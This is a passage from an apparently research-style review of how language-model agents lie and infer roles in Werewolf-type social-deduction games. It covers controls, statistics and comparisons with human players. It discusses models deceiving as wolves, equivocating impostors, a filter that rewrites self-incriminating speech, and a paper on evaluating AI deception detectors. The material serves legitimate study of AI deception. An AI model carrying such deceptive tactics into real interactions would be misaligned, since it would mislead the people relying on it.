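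w(3, 1) = 1 − 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.50

w(5, 1) = (1 − 1.5 × 1/5) × 0.50 = 0.35

w(5, 2) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70

w(7, 2) = 4/7 × 0.70 + 3/7 × 0.35 = 0.55

The wolves' win rate falls from 77% to 55%. With a lift of 2, the same four lines give 33%, 20%, 47% and 31%. Multiplying the steps out gives a short formula for the village's chance of winning from (7, 2):

2k²(5 − k)/35.

It holds up to k = 2.5, the point at which every vote at (5, 2) hits a wolf.

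By the formula, a village that wins 45% of its games has a lift of 1.5 only if the lift is the same in every state. A village also wins 45% if it votes no better than chance while both wolves are alive and hits the last wolf 2.2 times as often as chance. The MafiaScum players were closer to this second pattern. Distinguishing the two patterns requires counting hits in each state.

Counting hits also makes better use of the data than counting wins, because a game that starts at (7, 2) has about two and a half votes but only one result. We calculate that for a village whose lift is constant and close to 1, counting hits needs about a quarter fewer games to reach the same precision.

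Huang and Xiao prefer a measure they call tilt, the amount a village adds to the log-odds of hitting a wolf. Unlike a lift, a tilt cannot push a probability above 100%. Doubling the odds at every vote is a tilt of 0.69. At (7, 2), this cuts the wolves' win rate to 54%, about the same as a lift of 1.5 does.

A single average can mislead with this measure too. In one setting, 70 agents, six of them wolves, each read 12 statements a day. Their votes had an average tilt of −0.37, worse than chance, yet the village won 18 of 40 games, about 23 percentage points more than that tilt predicts. Most of the bad votes came in the first ten days, but late votes decide large games, and after day 20 the votes were back to about chance.

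The village's vote includes the wolves' ballots, so a researcher measuring how well villagers judge should count each villager's ballot individually and count the seer's ballots separately. At (7, 2), the chance level for a villager's ballot is 2/6 instead of 2/7, because villagers don't vote for themselves.

### Updating a belief after one vote

At the same (7, 2) table, an ordinary villager starts by giving each of the six others a 1/3 chance of being a wolf. One of them, Dev, votes for Femi. The village eliminates Femi, whose card turns out to be a villager's. Suppose that wolves cast a vote like Dev's 80% of the time and villagers 50%. The chance that Dev is a wolf becomes

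(1/3 × 0.80) / (1/3 × 0.80 + 2/3 × 0.50) ≈ 0.44.

Rates like these can come from a model of how people vote. Suppose everyone votes at random, except that wolves never vote for each other. If Dev is a villager, he can vote for any of six players, and three of them are innocent players other than the observer, so the rate is 50%. If he is a wolf, he has only five possible targets, and four of them are innocent players other than the observer, so the rate is 80%.

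This model also shows how little Dev's vote matters. Once Femi's card is face up, the two wolves must be among the other five players, so each one's chance of being a wolf rises from 33% to 40%. Having voted for Femi raises Dev's chance by only four more points.

The other source is a count from earlier games, and the answer depends heavily on the result. If villagers vote for innocent players 70% of the time instead of 50%, the belief rises only to 36%. If wolves vote for innocent players less often than villagers do, say 50% of the time against 80%, Dev's vote is evidence that he is innocent, and the belief falls to 24%.

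Some voting habits are much stronger evidence of a player's role. In Huang and Xiao's silent games, wolves voted for a fellow wolf 0.61% of the time, compared with 16.1% by chance, while villagers voted for wolves at about the chance rate. Seeing a player vote for someone who turns out to be a wolf should therefore cut the estimated probability that the player is a wolf from 1/3 to about 2%. The same inference can mislead at a table of people, as it did in the example game when Gus came to trust Hana after she had voted against Boris.

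A second vote like Dev's would raise the belief to 56% only if the two votes are independent. If Dev is following a friend who keeps being wrong, the second vote is much weaker evidence than the first.

### Scoring what players believe

*Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* asked its agents to rate each player from 0 to 4 for each of the four roles. Role-estimation accuracy is the rating for the player's true role divided by the sum of the four ratings. An agent that rates a wolf 2 for wolf, 1 for villager, 1 for seer and 0 for doctor scores 0.5. Agents running GPT-4o-mini averaged about 0.30 when rating wolves. Equal ratings for all four roles would score 0.25, and ratings in proportion to the number of players in each role would score 0.29, so the agents had learned almost nothing from the discussion. The average may overstate how well they inferred roles, because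 the formula seems to include ratings from the other wolf, who already knows its partner's role.

A simpler measure is the role hit rate, the share of a player's role predictions that are correct. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports hit rates for models playing eight-player Werewolf. Before playing, the models answered a questionnaire on whether they prefer to persuade or to accommodate. Those that leaned towards persuading had hit rates of 35–42%, and those that leaned towards accommodating had hit rates of 44–53%.

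In further games with fixed roles, the village's hit rate closely followed its win rate. One line-up had a hit rate of 47% and a win rate of 55%, and another had 73% and 90%. But the hit rate averages give the seer and the witch together as much weight as all four ordinary villagers. In the 73% line-up, ordinary villagers scored 57.5%. Wolves scored between 2.5% and 17.5%, although they know who the wolves are. The measure therefore seems to record whom players accuse, which for wolves is quite different from what they believe.

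Suspicion scores have a similar problem. In Mittal's games, players rated every statement, and the running score was 70% the latest rating and 30% the previous score. A rating from three statements earlier keeps less than 2% of the weight, so when a player catches a wolf in a contradiction, the rating for that statement soon has almost no effect on the score.

Probabilities allow a stricter test, called calibration. Of all the players a villager considers 70% likely to be wolves, about 70% should actually be wolves. The Brier score, also used to test the Mini-Mafia formula, is the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a wolf and 0 for anyone else. It reflects both calibration and how well the beliefs separate wolves from villagers.

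Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, kept such probabilities in a separate program. The agents played nine-player games with three wolves. After each claim, vote or death, the program changed the log-odds of each role by the product of a base weight, the direction of the evidence and the speaker's credibility. Dev's vote in the example above adds ln 1.6, or 0.47. Gao and colleagues set the weights by hand, so the results are not exact probabilities.

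The program's beliefs had a Brier score of 0.160, compared with 0.234 for always answering 3/8, the share of wolves among the other eight players. Its top suspect was a wolf 69% of the time. Both results include the beliefs it kept on behalf of the wolf players, who start out knowing who the wolves are. When only the village side received beliefs, the top suspect was a wolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% by chance, and the program gave wolves an average probability only four percentage points higher than it gave everyone else.

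Comparing a belief with the correct probability given the same evidence is better still, because a justified 70% belief turns out wrong three times in ten. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) did this in a board game with hidden information, where a program can track the exact probabilities, and found that the model's statements about its beliefs were fluent but poorly calibrated. In Werewolf, a program can also calculate exact probabilities from the cards and night results. When the evidence is what players say, the correct probability depends on how often those particular players lie.

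### Wrong logic from known facts

A player may vote badly because they reason incorrectly from facts everybody knows, give too much or too little weight to what others say, or fail to act on a sound belief. To find out which, a researcher can pause the game before a vote and ask each villager what is certain, how likely each player is to be a wolf, and whom they will vote for.

Logic is easiest to test when the other players follow a script. In *SocialMaze* (2025), the model watches without speaking or picking a target, so a wrong answer can't be a tactic. Scripted investigators always report their deductions truthfully, a criminal chooses statements strategically, and the model may be wrong about its own role.

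*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used records of real games between people rather than live players. A small language model translated each record into constraints, and a conventional program, the solver, worked out which assignments of roles fitted them. A dead player's card is a hard constraint, so it rules out any assignment that contradicts it. At the (7, 2) table, the villager starts with 15 possible pairs of wolves, and Femi's card leaves 10. Each of the other five players is in four of those 10 pairs, which is where the 40% came from.

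Claims, suspicions and votes are soft constraints. Agreement with a direct claim multiplies a role assignment's weight by a large factor, while agreement with a vague suspicion or a vote increases it only slightly. Dividing each assignment's weight by the total gives its probability.

The table shows the average probability given to each player's true role, from the viewpoint of someone with only public information, in games where no one on the good side lied about their role.

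| Method | Avalon | Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with the whole discussion | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Solver, hard constraints only | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Solver, with claims and suspicions | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown the solver's answer | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The language model did worse than random guessing in both games. In Mafia it improved to 0.66 when it saw only the current round's discussion, so the discussion from earlier rounds was hurting its performance. Its clearest failure of logic came when it took the viewpoint of a mafia member, who can be certain of every role. It gave the true roles an average probability of 0.59, and only 0.89 even when it was shown the solver's correct answer.

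Larger models did hardly any better, with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 scoring 0.15 and 0.16 on Avalon. Xu, Meng and colleagues conclude that the problem is conceptual and that structured reasoning will remain essential as models improve. That is a broad conclusion to draw from models from 2024 and early 2025, none of which does the long step-by-step reasoning that newer models do before answering.

In Mafia, the solver itself gained little from what the players said and how they voted, which together added 0.03 to what the cards alone gave. *CSP4SDG* also reports that the solver's single most likely assignment was right for 90% of Mafia players with hard constraints alone, and for 76% once suspicions were added. The 90% is hard to believe, because the cards leave all the remaining assignments equally likely and picking one of them should score about 70%. The program's way of breaking ties probably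 happened to favour the truth.

GRAIL, the agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), also hands the inference to a probability model.

### Wrong weight on speech

Yang and colleagues showed the same accusations to 40 models and recorded each model's beliefs on a scale from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). Larger models were better at telling the roles apart before the accusation. The gap between ratings of true wolves and true villagers was 0.8 points in the smallest models and about 1.3 in those with more than ten billion parameters.

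When a trusted player accused someone, suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. This similarity isn't a mistake in itself, because someone who trusts two accusers equally has no reason to respond to them differently, even if one of them is lying. Yang and colleagues, however, treat it as a sign of credulity.

The evidence for over-trust is stronger when the model distrusted the accuser. Since wolves mostly accuse villagers, an accusation from a probable wolf should make the target look more innocent. On average, the models still became more suspicious of the target, by 0.33 points when the distrusted accuser was a villager and 0.14 when it was a wolf. Only models with at least 30 billion parameters became less suspicious, by 0.12 points, and only when the accuser was actually a wolf. The experiment reminded each model of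 its earlier rating, which may have made the shifts smaller, and it did not include closed models such as GPT or Claude.

Speaking order can make the problem worse. Huang and Xiao compared games in which all the agents wrote statements at the same time with games in which they spoke in turn. The village voted better with simultaneous statements than with silence in all nine combinations of group size and wolf count. With 46 players and five wolves, simultaneous statements raised the village's win rate from 29% to 70%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the agents spoke in turn.

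Landslide votes, in which at least three quarters of the ballots went to one player, were about as common under simultaneous statements (about 13% of days) as under turn-taking (14%), so their frequency doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. But they hit wolves 2.53 times as often as chance under simultaneous statements and 1.08 times as often under turn-taking. Landslide days account for about two fifths of the difference in accuracy, and other days account for the rest.

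The agents copied what others said. Nearly half of all later statements named the day's first speaker, who was eliminated 1.66 times as often as a player in a random position would be. Wolves also copied useful signals until those signals became worthless. In the first games, before the agents had any notes from experience, wolves claimed to be ordinary villagers 2% of the time when they had heard nobody else do so, and 39% of the time after hearing three such claims.

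Players can also fail to benefit from good evidence. Huang and Xiao added a seer to some games with 26 players and four wolves. The village won 65% of these games, against 61% without a seer, a difference well within chance. If the other players had believed the seer and otherwise voted as well as before, the village should have won 77%. Disbelief may explain some of the shortfall, but in 40 of 46 cases the wolves killed the seer the night after the seer's announcement, so many seers had little time to help.

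### Correct belief, wrong vote

Gao and colleagues compared each agent's choices with the top suspect on the list it had received, and the two matched only 21% of the time. Yet the village won 39% of 200 games when all agents saw the lists, compared with 20.5% of 200 games with the same random seeds when no agent saw them.

Giving the lists only to the village side produced a 25% win rate, and giving them only to the wolves produced 31%, which doesn't fit the explanation that better-informed villagers vote better. Gao and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but witches did use their poison differently with the lists. They poisoned 29 players without the lists, 22 of them on their own side, and 11 with the lists, four of them on their own side.

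Pressing the agents harder to vote for their top suspect raised the share of votes that did so only from 25% to 28%, and the village won 36% of 80 games instead of 41%, a difference that could be chance. When the top suspect is barely more suspicious than the next, ignoring the list of suspects does little harm. Gao and colleagues therefore distinguish three types of deviation: harmful ones, justified ones, where the agent noticed something that the program missed, and strategic ones, such as a wolf voting against its partner. They haven't yet sorted their games into these types.

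Capable models' choices seem to match their beliefs much more closely when the models answer in private. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 situations from the Kaggle Werewolf games and asked each model 16 questions about whether a particular player was a wolf. Three questions asked for a probability in some form, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out if this were the last round.

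The researchers then tested whether one hidden number per situation, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. Across Werewolf and two other subjects, predictions for the strongest models ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single probability stated by the model retained over 90% of that predictive power. Asking a strong model for a probability is therefore a reasonable way to learn what it will do.

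Weaker models were less consistent when the same decision was worded differently. A bet that wins two points if the player is a wolf and loses one point otherwise is worth taking whenever the probability that the player is a wolf is above 1/3. Weaker models often required a higher probability to take this bet than to act when they were simply told to act above 1/3. Such a model can state a correct belief and still vote as if it held a different one.

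Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's stated beliefs change with the reasoning that precedes them. When Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model followed. A researcher who asks for a belief in one call and a vote in another may record an inconsistency only because the model reasoned about the case twice, so both answers should follow from the same reasoning.

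These tests measure consistency, so a model can pass them while being consistently wrong. They also leave out the pressure to go along with the group in a real game.

Players may also vote against their beliefs on purpose, so *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores votes and beliefs separately. It uses more than 80 televised games between people. At each vote, the model gets the information available to the winning side's best player. It then chooses a vote and, in a separate task, infers the opponents' roles. The vote counts as correct if it matches that player's. About half of the models scored below 0.50 on the whole test, which also includes questions about what to say. Matching a strong player is a looser standard than correct inference, though, because even the best player on the winning side sometimes votes for the wrong person.

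## Language models compared with human players

Three studies in which language models played with people total only 71 games, too few for win rates to show whether a model plays any role better or worse than a person. Researchers also make comparisons that take fewer resources. Some give models a decision that a strong human player once faced and check whether they make the same choice. Others compare the results of models' games with records of games between people.

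Games that mix models and people show whether a side wins more often with a model or a person in the same seat. Comparing a model's choices with those of strong human players shows whether it plays like them, though a model could also win by playing differently. Records of models and people playing in separate games can reveal differences in behaviour, but their win rates are hard to compare because they faced different opponents.

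### DeepRole among people

The largest experiment in which people and AI played together used DeepRole, a program that couldn't talk. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the program, which was built to play five-player Avalon with Merlin in the majority and two players in the minority. It uses counterfactual regret minimisation to look some way ahead, and neural networks to estimate each side's chances beyond that point. It also rules out any assignment of roles that contradicts the results of the missions. It learned entirely by playing against itself.

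DeepRole played 2,189 games in mixed groups on the website ProAvalon. Everyone knew which players were bots. People could chat, but DeepRole neither wrote nor read messages. Serrino and colleagues compared DeepRole's performance as the fifth player with that of a person in the same position.

| Other four players | Fifth player | Won in the majority | Won in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 34.4% | 65.6% |
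| DeepRole | Person | 25.6% | 57.8% |
| People | DeepRole | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| People | Person | 40.3% | 59.7% |

When the other four players were copies of DeepRole, a fifth copy clearly did better than a person on either side. But this comparison favours the program, because copies that trained together share habits and a person gains nothing by talking to players who can't read.

Games with four people are a fairer test, but DeepRole played only 80 of them. It won 60%, compared with 48% for people in the same position. Part of that gap arose because DeepRole was dealt a minority role in 43 games, rather than the expected 32, and the minority wins more often. People with the same mix of roles would have won about 51%. The remaining nine-point gap would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

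Humans and DeepRole both fell well short of best play when they played as the majority. All-human majorities won 40% of these games, and majorities made up of DeepRole copies won 34%. Carminati and colleagues calculated that the majority can win two thirds of them if its members can send private messages, but the best possible win rate may be lower without private messages.

### Language models at a table with people

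GRAIL, the agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, uses a language model to write its messages and judge whether the conversation should raise or lower its suspicion of each player. A separate probability model, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games, draws conclusions from the votes and missions.

In the trial with people, 44 participants played six-player Avalon without special roles, which is effectively The Resistance. Two people formed the minority, and one person and three agents formed the majority. The participants didn't know that any agents were playing. Each group played one game with three GRAIL agents and one with three copies of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The majority won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 18.

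With best play on both sides, the majority wins this game one third of the time. At that rate, it would have less than a 1% chance of winning ten or more games out of 15. The human minority, who were novices, must therefore have played well below the best possible level. The trial had no games with four humans as the majority, so nobody knows whether a human team would have done as well against these novices.

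The players' votes can be compared more directly, because the person in the majority and the GRAIL agents saw the same public evidence and each knew only their own role. The GRAIL agents were better than the person at approving teams without a minority member and rejecting the others, and the difference was statistically significant. Much of this advantage probably came from the probability model. In games among agents, a version of GRAIL that ignored the conversation when forming its beliefs still won 75% of the time, even with a small language model.

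GRAIL was less certain who was in the minority when its opponents were people than when they were language models, and the paper concludes that people are better at deception. The win rates support this less clearly. Human minorities won a third of their games against GRAIL. Against all-GRAIL majorities, o4-mini won 10% of 20 games as the minority, DeepSeek-R1 won 30%, and ReCon, an agent built on GPT-4.1, won 55%.

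Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, placed one AI agent among human players in each of 21 text-chat games of Mafia, with a total of 64 participants. The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and decided when to speak as well as what to say. It won about as often as people did, both as a wolf and as a villager. But a difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in 21 games, and with roles dealt at random, the agent would have been a wolf in only about five.

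The participants knew that one player was an agent, and after each game they tried to name it. They were right 59.6% of the time, compared with about 15% for random guessing, though Eckhaus and colleagues describe this as a struggle to detect the agent. Message length may have helped the participants, since the agent's messages averaged 11 words and people's averaged four. Players who recognise the agent may trust it or vote against it for that reason alone, so its win rate doesn't measure only how well it lies or detects lies.

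The newest trial is part of He and colleagues' August 2026 study of persuasive and compliant models. Twelve people took part, after a questionnaire screened out eight others. Each joined seven models in a game with two wolves, a seer and a witch. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 (2022) to Gemini 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 (both 2026).

| Person's side | That side won with the person | That side won in a similar all-model line-up |
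|---|---|---|
| Village | 7 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
| Wolves | 8 of 10 | 9 of 20 |

These results suggest that people play worse than models as villagers but better as wolves. However, chance alone would produce the villager gap about three times in ten and the wolf gap about one time in eight. He and colleagues use the games only to check whether patterns from all-model games persist when a person joins.

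The conversation was also unnatural. On one day of a published sample game, all seven models opened their speeches with one of two stock sentences, so the person was easy to pick out. People might perform differently against models that talk freely.

### Agreement with human choices

Song and colleagues tested 15 models on decisions from televised Werewolf games. In the speech part of the test, a model had to pick from nine options the approach that the winning side's best player had taken. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 72% correct, and GPT-5-nano did worst, with 32%. Random guessing would give only 11%, although Song and colleagues describe the lowest score as close to random.

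Gemini 2.5 Pro led the next model by 11 percentage points on the written questions, but it may have had an advantage because Song and colleagues used it to write the questions and the wrong answers, which people then checked. It voted the same way as the human player 73% of the time, behind DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 78%. It came fifth at identifying opponents, where GPT-5 led with 62%.

On average, the models did best at choosing persuasive statements, answering 62% of questions correctly. They got only about 45% right when inferring roles, reasoning about deception or weighing up alternative courses of action. Song and colleagues report no human scores on the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models are worse than people at any of these tasks. Strong players often disagree, so another expert might also score well below 100%.

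*Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, a master's thesis (Bauer, 2025), makes a similar comparison using the game Secret Hitler, in which an informed minority of fascists plays against a majority of liberals. Each round, the players vote on a proposed government, which then passes a liberal or a fascist policy. One of the fascists is Hitler, and the fascists win immediately if the players elect Hitler as chancellor after three fascist policies have passed.

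Bauer had models replay decisive late rounds from games between experienced human players. Llama 3.3 70B voted the same way as the human expert about 60% of the time, compared with 54% for random votes. A program that followed fixed rules from a strategy guide agreed with the experts up to 87% of the time. Bauer concludes that language models can't yet outperform rule-based players in critical decisions.

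The rule-based program always votes yes when it is a liberal, so it can agree with experts without judging who is lying. A high agreement score is therefore poor evidence of skill at inference, and a model that scores low could still win.

### Models' games beside human records

Bauer also compared the models' win rates with those of human players. Each model played at least 100 five-player games against four copies of a simple bot that tracks the other players' reputations. The human win rates come from games on secrethitler.io. The games there that Bauer analysed in detail mostly had seven experienced players.

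| Player | Won as liberal | Won as fascist | Won as Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill 70B | 50% | 59% | 97% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 50% | 48% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 33% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 44% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41% | 24% | 80% |
| People | 45% | 58% | 55% |

Hitler needs to look trustworthy enough to be elected, and R1 Distill 70B, an agreeable model, seems to have won over the bots easily. Experienced people would probably be more suspicious, so the 97% doesn't mean that the model plays Hitler better than people do.

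The models' low win rates as fascists are also weak evidence that they play worse than people. Every model in the table wrote out its reasoning before acting and kept notes between rounds. Bauer tested Llama 3.3 70B with and without these aids. Without them, it won 55% of its games as a fascist, close to the human 58%. Written reasoning alone lowered that to 32%, and both aids together to 36%.

The thesis's headline figure, a win rate up to 23.2% worse for fascist roles, refers to this drop, which compares a model with itself rather than with people. The drop is also uncertain, because a player is the ordinary fascist in only one game out of five. With 20 such games in each setting, a drop of that size would happen by chance about one time in eight. Bauer ran more than 100 games per setting, so the evidence may be somewhat stronger.

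Some reasoning models also revealed their private reasoning in the public chat. Bauer attributes this partly to the software cutting off long reasoning before its end marker, so some failures to deceive were technical faults.

The models' games lasted about eight rounds on average, compared with 13 for people's games. Bauer links this to the models approving governments more often, with yes votes between 55% and 95% of the time rather than the 53% for people. That may partly explain the difference, but four of the five players in each of the models' games were bots, and the human groups were larger.

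*Hidden in Plain Text* concludes instead that models are better than people at deceiving. It compares 35 games among GPT-4o agents with 28 games among people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo read each game up to the end of a given day and then had two guesses at who the wolves were. It identified at least one wolf in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones.

The difference is too small to support that conclusion. Human groups were slightly smaller on average, which made guessing easier, so random guessing would give 38% for the models and 40% for people. The averages also count each game up to four times, once for each day. Even if the transcripts were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. On the fourth day the order reversed, and the models found a wolf in seven of nine games, compared with five of eight for people.

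The transcripts also differed in length, averaging about 30,000 words for a model game and about 430 for a human game. The paper argues that length didn't impair the detector, because its guesses improved when it was given more days of a game. But that doesn't show how well it would have done if the models had written as briefly as people.

These games could be a better comparison than the paper's. They had no special roles and ended at parity, so random elimination gives the wolves a 78.4% chance of winning from (10, 2), where all the model games started. The paper doesn't compare win rates, but both sets of transcripts are public. Counting the winners would give a small sample of human games with talking and no special roles, which the older records lack.

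### Where models stand in each role

Language models playing as ordinary villagers have not clearly done better or worse than people. GRAIL judges the other players better than novices do, but it uses a separate probability model.

Language models may still be worse than people at playing wolves. GRAIL found human opponents harder to read than language models, and wolves in the August 2026 games did better with a person on their team, but neither result is firm. DeepRole clearly outperforms people on the minority team only when all the other players are copies of DeepRole.

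No sound comparison exists for the seer, doctor or witch. Even DeepRole's published results combine Merlin's with those of the majority's ordinary players. No one seems to have published a trial in which people play with models of the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generation.

Settling these questions with win rates would take a large trial. A researcher would need about 800 games with a model in a given seat, and another 800 with a person there, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of seven percentage points. That is about the spread between the best and worst models in the Kaggle games.

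Researchers can detect a difference in judgement with fewer games if they compare individual votes instead of win rates. When a person and a model are both ordinary villagers in the same game, they have almost the same evidence, so a researcher can compare how often each votes for a wolf. Measuring deception is harder, because it requires comparing how villagers vote when a wolf is a person with how they vote when it is a model. The villagers shouldn't know which players are models, and the models' messages should be about as long as people's.

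## What a gap from the baseline shows about deception and inference

A wolf win rate well away from its baseline shows that the players weren't voting at random, but different kinds of play can produce the same rate. In a game with seven players, two wolves and no special roles, the wolves win 77.1% of games if eliminations are random. If they win only 65%, they may lie badly, refuse to lie or vote against each other, or the villagers may be good at spotting wolves. A researcher can tell these explanations apart by replacing one side at a time with players whose behaviour is known and checking whether the gap remains.

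The first step is to rule out causes other than deception and inference. The gap should be larger than the margin of error, and two control runs should each give 77.1%, one with random voters in every seat and one in which every agent is told that it is an ordinary villager. The next step is to measure the detection lift in each state to find the days on which the gap arises.

### Three patterns and their causes

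| Wolves' win rate | Possible cause | Control | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below baseline | Wolves vote against each other | Random voters play the village | Wolves still win less than 77.1% |
| | Wolves' speech gives them away | A copy of the model, told that it is a villager, writes the wolves' speeches | The gap shrinks or closes |
| | Wolves refuse to lie | The prompt says that all players have agreed to deception | The gap shrinks |
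| | Villagers judge well | A script votes on one crude clue | The script finds far fewer wolves than the villagers do |
| Above baseline | Wolves coordinate their votes | Random voters play the village | Wolves win about as often as before |
| | Wolves persuade villagers | Nobody may speak | Wolves win less often |
| | Wolves gain by lying | A filter blocks the wolves' false statements | Wolves win less often |
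| On baseline | Neither side affects the vote | Count the lift in each state, then use random voters | The lift is about 1 throughout, and wolves win 77.1% against random voters too |
| | Two effects cancel | Replace one side, then the other | The win rate moves away from 77.1% |

Coordination is the easiest cause to test, because nobody can persuade a random voter. Against random voters, poor coordination can lower the wolves' win rate from 89.6% to 77.1%, but no further unless the wolves target each other.

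Clues and good judgement are harder to separate, since a clue matters only if somebody notices it. The wolves' speeches can be written by a copy of the model that doesn't know they are wolves, which removes any clue that comes from knowing one's role. Cui and colleagues tried something similar outside live play. They took 200 moments at which a villager had spoken and had six models write a new speech for each. When a model was told it was a wolf but should speak as a villager, it used more words expressing certainty than when it was told it was a villager. The difference shows that knowing the role can change the speech, though a listener could hardly use it, since it was only about one extra match with their word list per 600 words.

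The game software can also hide a wolf's weaknesses. In Mirakhor's Among Us experiments, the filter that rejected self-incriminating remarks raised the share of impostors' statements containing a deceptive alibi from 17.8% to 54.6%. Researchers measuring how well a model lies unaided should report results without such help.

If the wolves win more often than the baseline, the silent games show how much of that advantage comes from talking, but not all of that talk is lying. A wolf can steer a vote by pointing out a villager's real mistake. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that impostors in Among Us mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. A filter that blocks only false statements would leave equivocation in place, so it would measure the value of lying but not of deception as a whole.

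### A worked example

Suppose one model plays all seven seats for 400 games. Each game starts with a day, and the players speak in turn and vote simultaneously. The wolves win 280 games, or 70%, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points, so their win rate is clearly below the 77.1% baseline. Both control runs give the expected results.

The first vote removes a wolf in 200 games, compared with 114 expected by chance. Later votes do no better than chance, so the first vote accounts for the whole gap. If the village votes at random after the first day, it wins 46.7% of games when it removed a wolf that day and 13.3% when it removed a villager. The average of the two is 30%.

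The researcher now has the model's wolves play 400 games against random voters. They win 316, or 79%, so they barely coordinate their votes. This explains why they get no bonus from collusion, but not why they fall below 77.1%.

Next, a copy of the model that has been told it is a villager writes the wolves' speeches. The first vote now removes a wolf in 118 of 400 games, about what chance would give, so the clue must have been in the wolves' original speeches.

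In the original logs, the wolves' first speeches look short. A script that always picks the player with the shortest first speech would have found a wolf in 180 of the 400 games, nearly as many as the villagers did. The villagers may have used that clue or a subtler one, but their success doesn't require any skill beyond counting words.

The wolves' private reasoning often includes a remark that it would be better to say little than to lie. So the researcher adds a sentence to the prompt saying that everyone has agreed to deception as part of the game, and runs another 400 games. The first vote removes a wolf in 144 of them, or 36%. Adding the sentence eliminates about two thirds of the excess over chance.

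The researcher can report that these wolves give themselves away on the first day, largely because they are reluctant to lie. The original 70% would have been poor evidence that the model can't lie or that its villagers could catch a willing liar.

### Why a match with theory need not mean good play

A village of confused agents that votes at random will lose to the wolves in 77% of games, the rate theory predicts, unless the wolves coordinate their votes. A 77% win rate therefore doesn't show that both sides played well. The wolves' skill at talking makes no difference against such a village, because its votes don't depend on what anyone says. Even a wolf that confessed would be voted out no more often than any other player.

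Opposite deviations from the baseline can also cancel out. Suppose a village finds wolves only 0.6 times as often as chance while both are alive, perhaps because the wolves mislead it, and 1.65 times as often as chance once one is dead. It wins 22.9% of its games, the same as it would by drawing lots, so you can't see either the deception or the inference from the overall win rate.

Good play on both sides can also cancel out. If a model's wolves win 89% of games against random voters but 77% against its own villagers, the wolves are coordinating well and the villagers are offsetting that advantage.

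Averaging a model's results over both sides hides even more. *CaM-Wolf* tested each version of its agent as the village and as the wolves against the same GPT-4o opponent. A version without free-form reasoning won 24% of games as the village and 76% as the wolves, which the paper averages to 50%. Any agent playing against its equal would average 50%, however lopsided the game is.

### Why beating the baseline is no paradox

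An equilibrium strategy protects against the strongest opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would beat that opponent but lose to anyone who noticed and switched to scissors.

The village's lottery works the same way. It guarantees the village a 22.9% chance of winning at (7, 2) against any wolves, but it makes no use of the clues that weak wolves provide. In the worked example, voting for the shortest speaker finds a wolf on the first day 45% of the time. If the village votes this way on the first day and draws lots for the rest of the game, it wins 28.3% of games. Wolves who know the rule can talk longer so that the first vote always removes a villager, which reduces the village's win rate to 13.3%.

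The rule is therefore worth using only if the village is at least 63% sure that the wolves don't know about it. A village that beats the baseline has found a good response to these particular wolves, and might do worse than the baseline against others.

Wolves can exploit villagers too. If villagers vote based on what they hear instead of drawing lots, they lose the guarantee that wolves win at most 77.1% of games, and persuasive wolves can win more often.

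How much a player gains by deceiving depends on the game as well as the opponent. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) proves that the gain can be arbitrarily large in some games and zero in others. In randomly generated games, deceiving one particular type of opponent helped much more on average when one player's gain was the other's loss, as in two-sided Werewolf, than when the players' interests could overlap. The gain in those competitive games also grew with the number of available actions. So a wolf's advantage over the baseline isn't a general measure of its ability to deceive.

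### Whether lying in a game counts

Even when a wolf clearly wins by lying, it is playing the role the game assigned it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether this kind of role-play is strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. An actor says false things without trying to fool the audience. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test prompt about a secret agent who has to hide a security breach, it wrote the lie as a scene and described the agent's posture. They take this as a sign that the model regarded the prompt as fiction.

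They also distinguish deception that depends on what the listener believes from behaviour that merely happens to mislead. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the listener's beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes. In Werewolf, a wolf that still claims to be the seer after the real seer's card has been revealed is probably repeating a stock move. Mittal's wolves kept voting for the jester even though that loses them the game, which suggests that some of what looks like strategy is habit.

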